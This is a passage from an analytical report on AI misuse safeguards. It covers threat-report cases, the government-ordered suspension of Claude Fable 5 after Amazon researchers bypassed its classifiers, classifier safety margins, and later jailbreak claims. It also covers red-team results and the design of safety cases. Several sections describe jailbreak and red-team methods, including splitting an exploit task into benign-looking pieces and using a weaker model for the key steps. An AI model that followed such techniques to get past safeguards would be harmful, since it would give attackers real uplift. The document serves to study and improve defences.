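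| Misuse | First known case | Early general ban | First specific measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion with a coding agent | July 2025 | OpenAI's 2023 ban on generating malware | Anthropic classifier, announced August 2025 |
| Largely automated espionage | September 2025 | The same ban, and an Anthropic rule on network break-ins that took effect that month | Better Anthropic cyber classifiers, announced November 2025 |
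| Large-scale distillation | Late 2024 (suspected) | OpenAI's 2023 terms against using its output to build competing models | Anthropic detection classifiers, announced February 2026 |

In each case, developers had a general ban in place before the misuse and added a specific measure afterward. They had thought of extortion, spying and copying, but had not prepared for an agent that did most of a criminal's work, or for copying on this scale. A ban in a policy document does little unless somebody builds a way to detect violations.

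Distillation is also a real example of the problem that the false clinic bookings illustrated earlier. Most of the exchanges could pass as ordinary work, and the harm, if there is one, comes from collecting millions of them. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. Whether distillation belongs on a list of harms is debatable, since the most obvious victim is the company whose model is copied. Anthropic argues that distillation also spreads advanced abilities to models that may lack safeguards. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, the model's classifiers covered three areas: distillation, cybersecurity, and biology and chemistry.

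Threat reports contain only the misuse that someone detected. All three cases were large, which made them easier to notice, and two involved break-ins that victims or security firms might have discovered anyway. The reports may therefore lack a completely unlisted harm because developers' lists are good, or because investigators mostly find what they are looking for. Zhang and colleagues used Claude's self-assessments to find large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

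Better records would help. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models, including from business customers, for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It almost always deletes the records after that. The zero-day attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's study lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. If a jailbreak stayed secret for that long, the remaining records would cover only about the last tenth of its use.

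### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the model's safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner also sent it harmful cyber requests, both on their own and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief pre-release test.

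On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

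The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

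Officials blamed both the bypass and Anthropic's response to it. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department acted because another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Fox Business also reported that the bypass gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A White House official, in a Politico quote cited by IAPP, called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass.

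Anthropic gave a very different account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities the jailbreak revealed were minor and already known. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a finding, all new releases of leading models would essentially stop. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. According to Axios, Anthropic had also told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

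Most of the claims about who ignored whom come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so they do not establish whether Anthropic was slow to act or had too little information to act. The disagreement over what the bypass could do is easier to examine.

### What the bypass made possible

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could each identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

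Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She was one of the few outsiders to comment after reading the report, but Anthropic had given it to her, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer.

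The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results gave an attacker little or no uplift, because an attacker could have found the same vulnerabilities with a model already available. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because Amazon may not have tried to get the most out of it. A direct test would use the same bypass to ask for flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but the comparison does not establish that.

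Fortune (2026) reported that officials still believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities after hearing Anthropic's argument. However, the officials quoted by Axios and Fox Business did not name any result that a weaker model could not have produced. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, although it made the comparison itself and wanted the model back on sale.

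Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the behavior Amazon had reported, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also says researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

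The 99% figure applies to an attack that Anthropic had already studied for two weeks. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, retraining worked less well against modified jailbreaks than against the originals, so variants of Amazon's technique may well succeed more often than the technique itself. The 19 days also don't measure how quickly Anthropic can respond to a new attack, because they included negotiations with the government.

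The Fable 5 case shows that a bypass can survive extensive testing. Anthropic and its partners had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and Amazon still reported a bypass two days after launch. One case can't show how often a bypass leads to serious harm. Even if a single bypass, picked at random, turned out to be harmless, the exact calculation behind the rule of three would still allow up to 95% of other bypasses to be harmful. Amazon also reported what it found, whereas a criminal would have had good reason to keep it secret and look for more.

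### The safety margin

Anthropic attributes the bypass's limited effect to a safety margin. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose each request has a true danger score from 0 to 100, and serious harm begins at *H*. The classifier blocks every request that appears to score above a lower threshold, *T*. If a jailbreak makes requests look *d* points safer than they are, it gets through anything with a true score up to *T* + *d*. Serious harm gets through only if

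*d* > *H* − *T*.

The margin is *H* − *T*, so with *H* at 80 and *T* at 50, it is 30 points. A disguise that lowers a request's apparent score by 20 points lets through requests with a true score of up to 70, which is short of serious harm. If the disguise lowers the score by 40 points, requests with a true score of up to 90 get through, and the margin is too small to keep out all seriously harmful ones.

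The calculation doesn't depend on how the disguise works, so a margin can protect against techniques that nobody has thought of. But the developer doesn't know *d* in advance, just as the developer in latent adversarial training doesn't know how far a new attack will move a model's activations. Real disguises also take more points off some requests than others. A universal jailbreak would be a disguise with a large *d* across a whole class of requests, and no practical margin would stop it.

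After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data to an attacker | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block for general users |
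| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, studying past attacks | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |
| Out of scope | Fraud and scams without malware, cheating in games, stealing from cryptocurrency wallets | Leave to other classifiers, or allow |

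The margin consists mostly of the third row and some of the fourth. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the third row because weaker models could find them too. The exploit code is harder to place because writing exploits is in the second row, among the things the classifiers are supposed to stop. That result seems to have got through the margin if judged by its category, but not if judged by uplift, since Haiku 4.5 could do the same.

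Part of the boundary also moves as other models improve. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find belongs in the second row, but it moves to the third once several widely available models can find it. Policy can move the boundary too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, as it already did with Claude Opus 5. The classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers are more likely to need such searches. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the policy also permits, in some cases, inputs that demonstrate a flaw. The release came less than three months after the government stopped Fable 5 over a report of this kind, and the new policy permits most of what that report described.

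### The cost in false alarms

A wider margin blocks more harmless requests, and the number blocked grows faster than the margin. Most ordinary requests score far below the danger level, so each further drop in the threshold catches more of them than the last. In the earlier example, suppose that 2% of ordinary requests score between 50 and 80, and another 6% score between 30 and 50. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 would widen the margin from 30 points to 50, but raise the share of ordinary requests in it from 2% to 8%.

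Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch, and acknowledged that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. The classifier it added after the suspension flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The fallback model made this easier to tolerate. A person whose request triggered a classifier usually got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. Anthropic could therefore set a wider margin than a company whose classifier ends the conversation. But the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model, so it works best where the danger comes from abilities that model lacks.

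The safety margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all requests when it launched Fable 5. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic's newest models had not been trained for the task, yet they did better than sophisticated models built specifically for proteins. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic had no reliable way to separate harmful requests from useful ones.

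This gave Fable 5 some protection against harms nobody had listed. A classifier that blocks a whole subject can stop a request without identifying the particular biological threat, provided the request looks like biology. But doctors, students and patients also lost the stronger model's help with ordinary questions. Anthropic judged this better than holding the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

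On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms and help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology or drug research.

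The narrower classifier probably gives up little protection against the harms Anthropic had in mind, since the company checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. The loss of protection against unforeseen harms is harder to measure, because no one can write a test for a harm they haven't thought of. A biological harm that looks like an everyday medical question would now get through. Still, blocking nearly all of biology indefinitely to guard against that possibility would have sacrificed a lot of legitimate use.

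Developers can sometimes reduce false alarms without narrowing the margin. Anthropic chose a wider cyber margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet Fable 5.1 set off fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, partly because Anthropic permitted more kinds of request. A more accurate classifier also helps, since it gives harmless requests lower scores, so fewer of them fall near the threshold.

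### Claims of later jailbreaks

Several people claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 during its first month. In June, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of its answers on sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak, because a real one would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and provide meaningful help. That is a reasonable standard for measuring danger, but it lets Anthropic decide what help counts as meaningful.

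On 4 July, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) described another claim, which the security researcher Vitto Rivabella had made in posts on X. The headline overstated the claim, since Rivabella reported only partial success after many attempts, with mixed results that included disinformation and potentially harmful material. The system remained hard to control, and Red Hot Cyber did not describe the method as universal. The article is also weak evidence because it is based on one person's posts.

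Nobody appears to have confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 from that month, and FAR.AI's July test, which used fixed attacks, found none either. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. To count as critical on the company's scale, a jailbreak must generally be easy to find and use as well as broad and powerful. Anthropic's statement could therefore be true even if an expert had a universal jailbreak that was difficult to use or that few people knew about.

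Tests of Fable 5.1 were mostly reassuring. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker, trained on a wide range of strategies, that tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. It succeeded with two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Both firms worked under contract to Anthropic or with its cooperation, and both looked for cyber harms that the classifiers already covered.

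### Requests outside the margin

A margin around a listed harm protects only against misuse that resembles it. For example, a request for a convincing letter from a fake charity has nothing to do with hacking, and Anthropic places such scams outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. Widening the cyber margin would block more programmers long before it blocked such a letter. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the subjects on its out-of-scope list, but each would need its own margin.

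The 2025 extortion case falls on both sides of this line. Breaking into a network and removing the victim's data are both on the current block list, but working out how much a victim could afford to pay might look like ordinary financial analysis if someone asked for it separately. Distillation is even further from the list, because its requests can be about anything. Anthropic has to recognise it from patterns of use, and making the classifiers more cautious about dangerous subjects would not help.

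An attacker may also be able to use only permitted requests. Trajectory Labs, another firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. The firm found no universal jailbreak and obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions the testers split the task into pieces that were each defensive or educational, and in four of those sessions they obtained a working exploit by using a second, weaker model for the critical steps.

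Anthropic says that these successes took a lot of manual work and that the safeguards blocked any request that stated the real objective. It also expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, in which case the testers gained little from the stronger model. Anthropic had checked this for the Amazon report by running the same tasks on eight other models, but here it gives only an expectation. The flaws were also old and public, so the four sessions do not show how much Fable 5.1 would contribute, through requests made one piece at a time, to an attack that weaker models could not carry out alone.

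## Written arguments: how a safety case can allow for unknown attacks

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh test results, red-team reports and past misuse. A safety case sets out that judgement in writing so that others can check it. Clymer and colleagues wrote a detailed example for a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. Their argument covers unforeseen attack techniques fairly well but barely addresses unlisted kinds of harm.

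### Four claims

The top claim, C0, is that the AI assistant does not raise the risk from some class of harm above a threshold, *T*. The threshold is an expected amount of damage, such as a number of deaths per year. Three further claims support C0:

- **C1:** The assistant can push the risk above *T* in only one way, by helping novices along one particular pathway.
- **C2:** The risk from that pathway stays below *T* if the developer keeps its safeguards in place and follows its procedures.
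- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available.

A pathway is a specific route to harm, such as writing a computer virus. A novice is someone with little or no experience in the subject and less than $30,000 to spend.

Most of the argument supports C2, which depends on three conditions. The developer's tests must not underestimate the risk over the coming month, the estimated risk must be below *T*, and the developer must be able to correct the problem within a month of seeing the risk approach *T*.

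### From red-team hours to expected damage

Red-teamers try to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests written by experts, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. Each red-teamer's results form an effort curve, which shows how many requests that person got answered after a given number of hours. If the curve stays flat for 200 hours and then rises sharply, the red-teamer has probably found a universal jailbreak.

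Banning red-teamers' accounts during the test would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get past the identity checks. Finally, it combines the red-teamers' curves and extends the trend beyond the hours tested.

The argument requires red-teamers who are more skilled than the average novice and highly motivated to succeed. Clymer and colleagues would pay them large bonuses for success, drop contractors who did much worse than the rest, and hire no one who owned shares in the company. The red-teamers could also buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a novice might.

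The next step is to convert hours into damage. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year and *D* the average damage from a successful one. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time *t* on it, and *f*(*t*) describe how long people are willing to spend. The risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success, taking into account that some people give up sooner than others. The developer needs three versions of the success curve: *p*_none with no AI assistant, *p*_pre with an unguarded one, and *p*_post with a guarded one. The uplift is

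*U* = *R*_post − *R*_none.

The effort curves determine *p*_post. If a novice with the unguarded model would make *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 60 days, and many people would give up before then.

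The paper's equation for *R*_none mistakenly uses *p*_pre, the curve for the unguarded model, where the paper's definitions require *p*_none. Under the printed equation, a safeguard that did nothing would give an uplift of zero, and any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the assistant seem to reduce risk.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Twenty novices make an attempt each year, and each success does 1,000 units of damage.

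| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | 20 units | none |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 200 units | 180 units |
| Guarded assistant | 0.2% | 40 units | 20 units |

If *T* were 50 units, the developer could release the guarded assistant but not the unguarded one.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make them all conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same. If the assistant's availability led 60 people a year to try instead of 20, the expected damage with safeguards would be 120 units and the uplift would be 100, twice the threshold. A cautious developer would therefore use a high estimate for *a*, but large-scale attacks are so rare that this estimate is hard to choose.

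### When a new technique defeats the safeguards

The developer doesn't have to predict the technique that will break its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that a universal jailbreak eventually appears and makes the guarded assistant behave like the unguarded one. They simulate this many times, with novices starting their attempts on random dates, and measure how long the risk takes to pass *T*. The risk doesn't jump immediately, because even with full help a novice needs time to do anything on a large scale. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass *T*, and the developer allows itself one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, so it would finish in time.

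However, the three months start when the jailbreak appears, whereas the one month starts when the developer recognises the danger, so the developer has two months to notice it. Most of the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied stayed secret for much longer, so two months may not be enough. But a jailbreak that stays secret that long probably has few users, while in the simulation every novice gets it at once. The red team also keeps looking for jailbreaks after release.

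In the invented example, losing the safeguards raises the uplift from 20 units a year to 180, or by about 13 units a month. If the effect were immediate, one month without safeguards would bring the year's total to about 33 units, which is under the threshold of 50, and three months would bring it to 60.

The method works only if harm takes time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. They also assume that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, which seems doubtful once the jailbreak is in the news. The three months come from example settings, so a real developer would have to show that its own figure was at least that long.

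### A pathway that nobody listed

The total uplift is the sum of the uplift from every pathway,

*U*_total = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃ + …,

but a developer can add up only the pathways it knows about. Suppose the invented assistant also helps with a second kind of attack that nobody considered. Fifty people a year attempt it, each success does 200 units of damage, and the assistant raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 3%. The uplift from this pathway is 50 × 200 × 2.9%, or 290 units. The developer's estimate is still 20. More red-teaming would make the 20 more accurate without bringing it any closer to the true total of 310.

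C1 is supposed to rule this out by stating that no other pathway could push the risk above the threshold. Its only support is experts' assessment of tests for dangerous capabilities in the model. The experts may well be right, but they can assess only the capabilities that somebody thought to test.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is a critique of AI safety cases by researchers who study safety in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It objects to a safety case template for cyberattacks that puts evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument to connect the two. C1 has the same weakness. A proper argument would explain how the experts searched for pathways, which ones they rejected and why, and what discovery would change their minds.

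The top claim, C0, also covers only one class of harm. If that class is attacks that kill many people, C0 could be true even if the false bookings imagined earlier left clinics empty. Every safety case needs a limited scope, but because of that limit, C0 doesn't imply that the assistant is safe in general.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for a class with many routes to harm. The developer can test tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If red-teamers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with harder or more obviously harmful tasks of the same kind. These tests should provide evidence about unlisted types of malware, for example, but they provide little evidence about an unlisted harm unrelated to malware.

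Developers have made claims like C1 about real systems. Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. But the policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic did not yet understand it well enough. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, called this an obvious counterexample. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published their essay as the authors' own views. Their objection is sound even if one thinks extinction unlikely, because not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small.

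### Recording reasons for doubt

In a safety case, a "defeater" is a fact that would undermine a claim or the evidence for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that evidence rarely proves a claim and that a defeater can override it. A developer can therefore go through the claims one at a time, write down what might make each false, and record whether anyone has ruled it out. One possible defeater for C1 is that the experts tested only one copy of the model, while a thousand copies working together might do something that one copy cannot.

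A record like this makes it harder to forget an awkward possibility. Many industries keep hazard logs for a similar purpose and assign actions to each hazard. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to turn unknown risks into documented ones. Each documented risk then gets either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it. An AI developer could treat any misuse that fits no listed pathway as a near miss, even if it did little damage.

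But the people writing the list usually want to release the model. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she used the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, among the problems she sees in such arguments. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

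The bias could also spread to the reviewer. On a system-safety mailing list, Andrew Rae described Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging it. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias. In another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin added that safety-case assessors seemed to work much as civil aviation assessors do, with no sign of systematic bias.

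Ladkin's reply is evidence against the idea that safety cases are uniquely prone to bias, but it is based on one engineer's experience. AI reviewers also have far less to compare a new model with than aircraft assessors, who can compare a new design with decades of accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some of the criticism as based on false premises but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

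A developer could reduce the bias by paying outsiders to find defeaters, much as it pays them to find jailbreaks. It could also ask a separate team to argue the opposite case, that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of such "risk cases", noting that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. These are reasons not to rely on a risk case alone, but a developer could still write one to test a draft safety case. Neither exercise can identify a pathway that nobody thinks of.

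### Leaving room for unlisted harms

In the invented example, the developer calculated an uplift of 20 units against a threshold of 50. It could set aside the remaining 30 units for pathways it had missed and refuse to release any model whose known pathways used up that reserve. This is a safety margin in the risk estimate, whereas Anthropic's margin for Fable 5 was in the classifier.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers of this kind. They reviewed the safety frameworks of five AI companies, the newest from March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or provided for assigning any probabilities. The frameworks concentrated on identifying particular risks rather than estimating the total. Collman and colleagues think a developer should include unknown risks in its estimate even if the number is a guess, because other people can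 then criticise it and the developer can revise it.

The size of the reserve is a guess, and putting a number on it can make it look more scientific than it is. A developer eager to release could pick a small reserve, and nobody could prove it wrong. In the example, an overlooked pathway worth 290 units would far exceed a reserve of 30. But leaving the reserve out is also a guess, since it treats the unknown risk as zero. To make a first estimate, a developer could count the harmful uses of its past models that it had failed to list and estimate the damage they did. That record would probably understate the risk from a more capable model, so the reserve should grow with capability.

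Some risk thresholds are too low for any test to confirm. As an example, Buhl and colleagues give a yearly chance of one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, confirming this through observation alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. A developer that claims to meet this threshold therefore relies almost entirely on its argument, including the part about unlisted pathways.

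Larger reserves also have drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. British safety regulation commonly handles this trade-off by requiring companies to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Feakins and colleagues explain that a named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This makes someone answerable for the size of the reserve, though it doesn't reveal missing pathways.

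Collman and colleagues overstate one part of their case. They wrote that jailbreak protections tend to collapse within minutes or days of release and that there was no principled reason to expect this to change. In its 2026 tests, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two best-defended models, although experts had broken other strong systems in hours. But better jailbreak defenses don't resolve their main objection, because someone pursuing an unlisted harm may not need a jailbreak.

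### Layers that fail together

Developers use several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The chance that an attack gets past two of them is

*P*(past both) = *P*(past A) × *P*(past B, given that it got past A).

If safeguards A and B each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. But if half of the attacks that get past A also get past B, 0.5% get past both, which is fifty times as many.

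Software engineers made a similar assumption in N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes Knight and Leveson's 1984 test of the idea. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

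Six of the programs never failed, and every program got more than 99% of the tests right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and a California program failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

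The shared failures came largely from hard parts of the problem that different people misunderstood in similar ways. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but can go wrong on a computer that rounds its numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that appeared in other versions.

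Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested one fairly small program, that most of the programmers had little work experience, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile if engineers allowed for shared failures. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The evidence against assuming independence is strong for this program, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for AI safeguards.

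We have reason to expect AI safeguards to share failures too, because developers may train several of them on the same examples or build them from the same underlying model. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made them easy to write. Versions written by copies of one model could easily share more mistakes than those written by 27 students.

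For unlisted harms, the common specification is a bigger problem. Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected their specification and did not blame it for the shared faults. But if it had left out a type of missile, all 27 programs could have followed it perfectly and ignored that missile. An AI developer's list of harms is also a common specification. When refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier all start from that list, a request outside it may pass all three, and the second probability in the formula is close to 1.

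A developer can get more protection from layers that depend on different information. Cunningham and colleagues' probe worked well alongside a separate classifier partly because the two made different mistakes. A limit on how many bookings one account can make doesn't depend on a list of harmful subjects, so it could slow the false clinic bookings even if every classifier missed them. Developers should also measure how often the second layer stops attacks that got past the first, instead of multiplying the two average failure rates. They can measure this only for attacks they have, so the result is weaker evidence about new ones.

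Disagreement between layers can also help detect attacks. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A chatbot provider could similarly hold back an answer, or send it for a slower check, whenever two safeguards disagreed. This would catch some attacks that got past only one safeguard, but not those that got past both.

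### Watching for surprises

A safety case can specify in advance what would show it was wrong. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track, after release, the measurements their claims depend on, and decide which events, such as a new jailbreak or a major improvement to the system, will require an update to the safety case. For C2, the developer might track how long red-teamers take to find a jailbreak. For C1, it could track what share of the misuse investigators discover falls outside the listed pathways. If that share rises, the developer has reason to doubt C1 even if every red-team result is good.

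Investigators need a way to find such misuse without already knowing what it looks like. They could use the self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues had Claude write. They could also read a random sample of conversations, although misuse is so rare that most of the sample would contain none.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep looking for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues welcomed the promise but thought this defense would come too late, because "A scorpion can kill an explorer before they even know scorpions exist." Noticing a new kind of misuse early can prevent most of the damage if it builds up over thousands of false bookings or millions of copied answers. The objection is more serious if a single attack could kill thousands of people, since the developer may learn of the new category only from that attack.

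### Withdrawing quickly

Restricting access can stop further misuse even if no one has diagnosed what went wrong. Unlike a retrained classifier, it works equally well against a new jailbreak and a new category of harm. Anthropic's same-day withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that the technical part of restricting access can be fast.

The decision is likely to take longer, because withdrawal costs the company revenue and deprives customers of a service they may rely on, and because the evidence for an unforeseen harm will often be unclear at first. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise responding to new risks before release. A developer could also name the person with authority to withdraw a model and write down how much evidence that person needs.

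A company is more likely to restrict access to a product if it has planned for the lost income. Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic for dropping a commitment to manage its finances so that it could pause the training of more advanced models. That commitment covered training rather than the withdrawal of a released product, but a developer has to be able to afford either one. A developer that cannot afford to restrict access has a weaker claim to C2, because C2 assumes it will do so if nothing else works.

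Withdrawing a model can't undo harm that has already happened or recall copies that people have downloaded. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download therefore has to make almost its entire safety argument before release.

### Resilience in society

Some protection comes from outside the AI system. Clymer and colleagues leave such protection out of their example safety case but show where it would enter the formula. Measures that limit the damage from a successful attack lower *D*, and measures that make attacks harder to carry out lower the success curves. If better preparation halved *D* in the invented example, the guarded uplift would fall from 20 units to 10 and the unguarded uplift from 180 to 90. The risk without any AI would also halve.

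Resilience may be the best remedy for unlisted pathways because it can work even if the developer never discovers them. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and repair software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, regardless of which model or jailbreak they used. Similarly, a clinic that asked patients to confirm their appointments could cancel false bookings in time for real patients to take the slots.

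Resilience still requires some idea of what needs protecting. Repairing software doesn't help against a disease, and the confirmation system wouldn't stop fraud. Governments, hospitals and other companies would also have to do much of the work, so a developer can't truthfully count a measure in its safety case until it is in place. Developers might also use the promise of future resilience to justify releasing a dangerous model now.

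### Do safety cases make systems safer?

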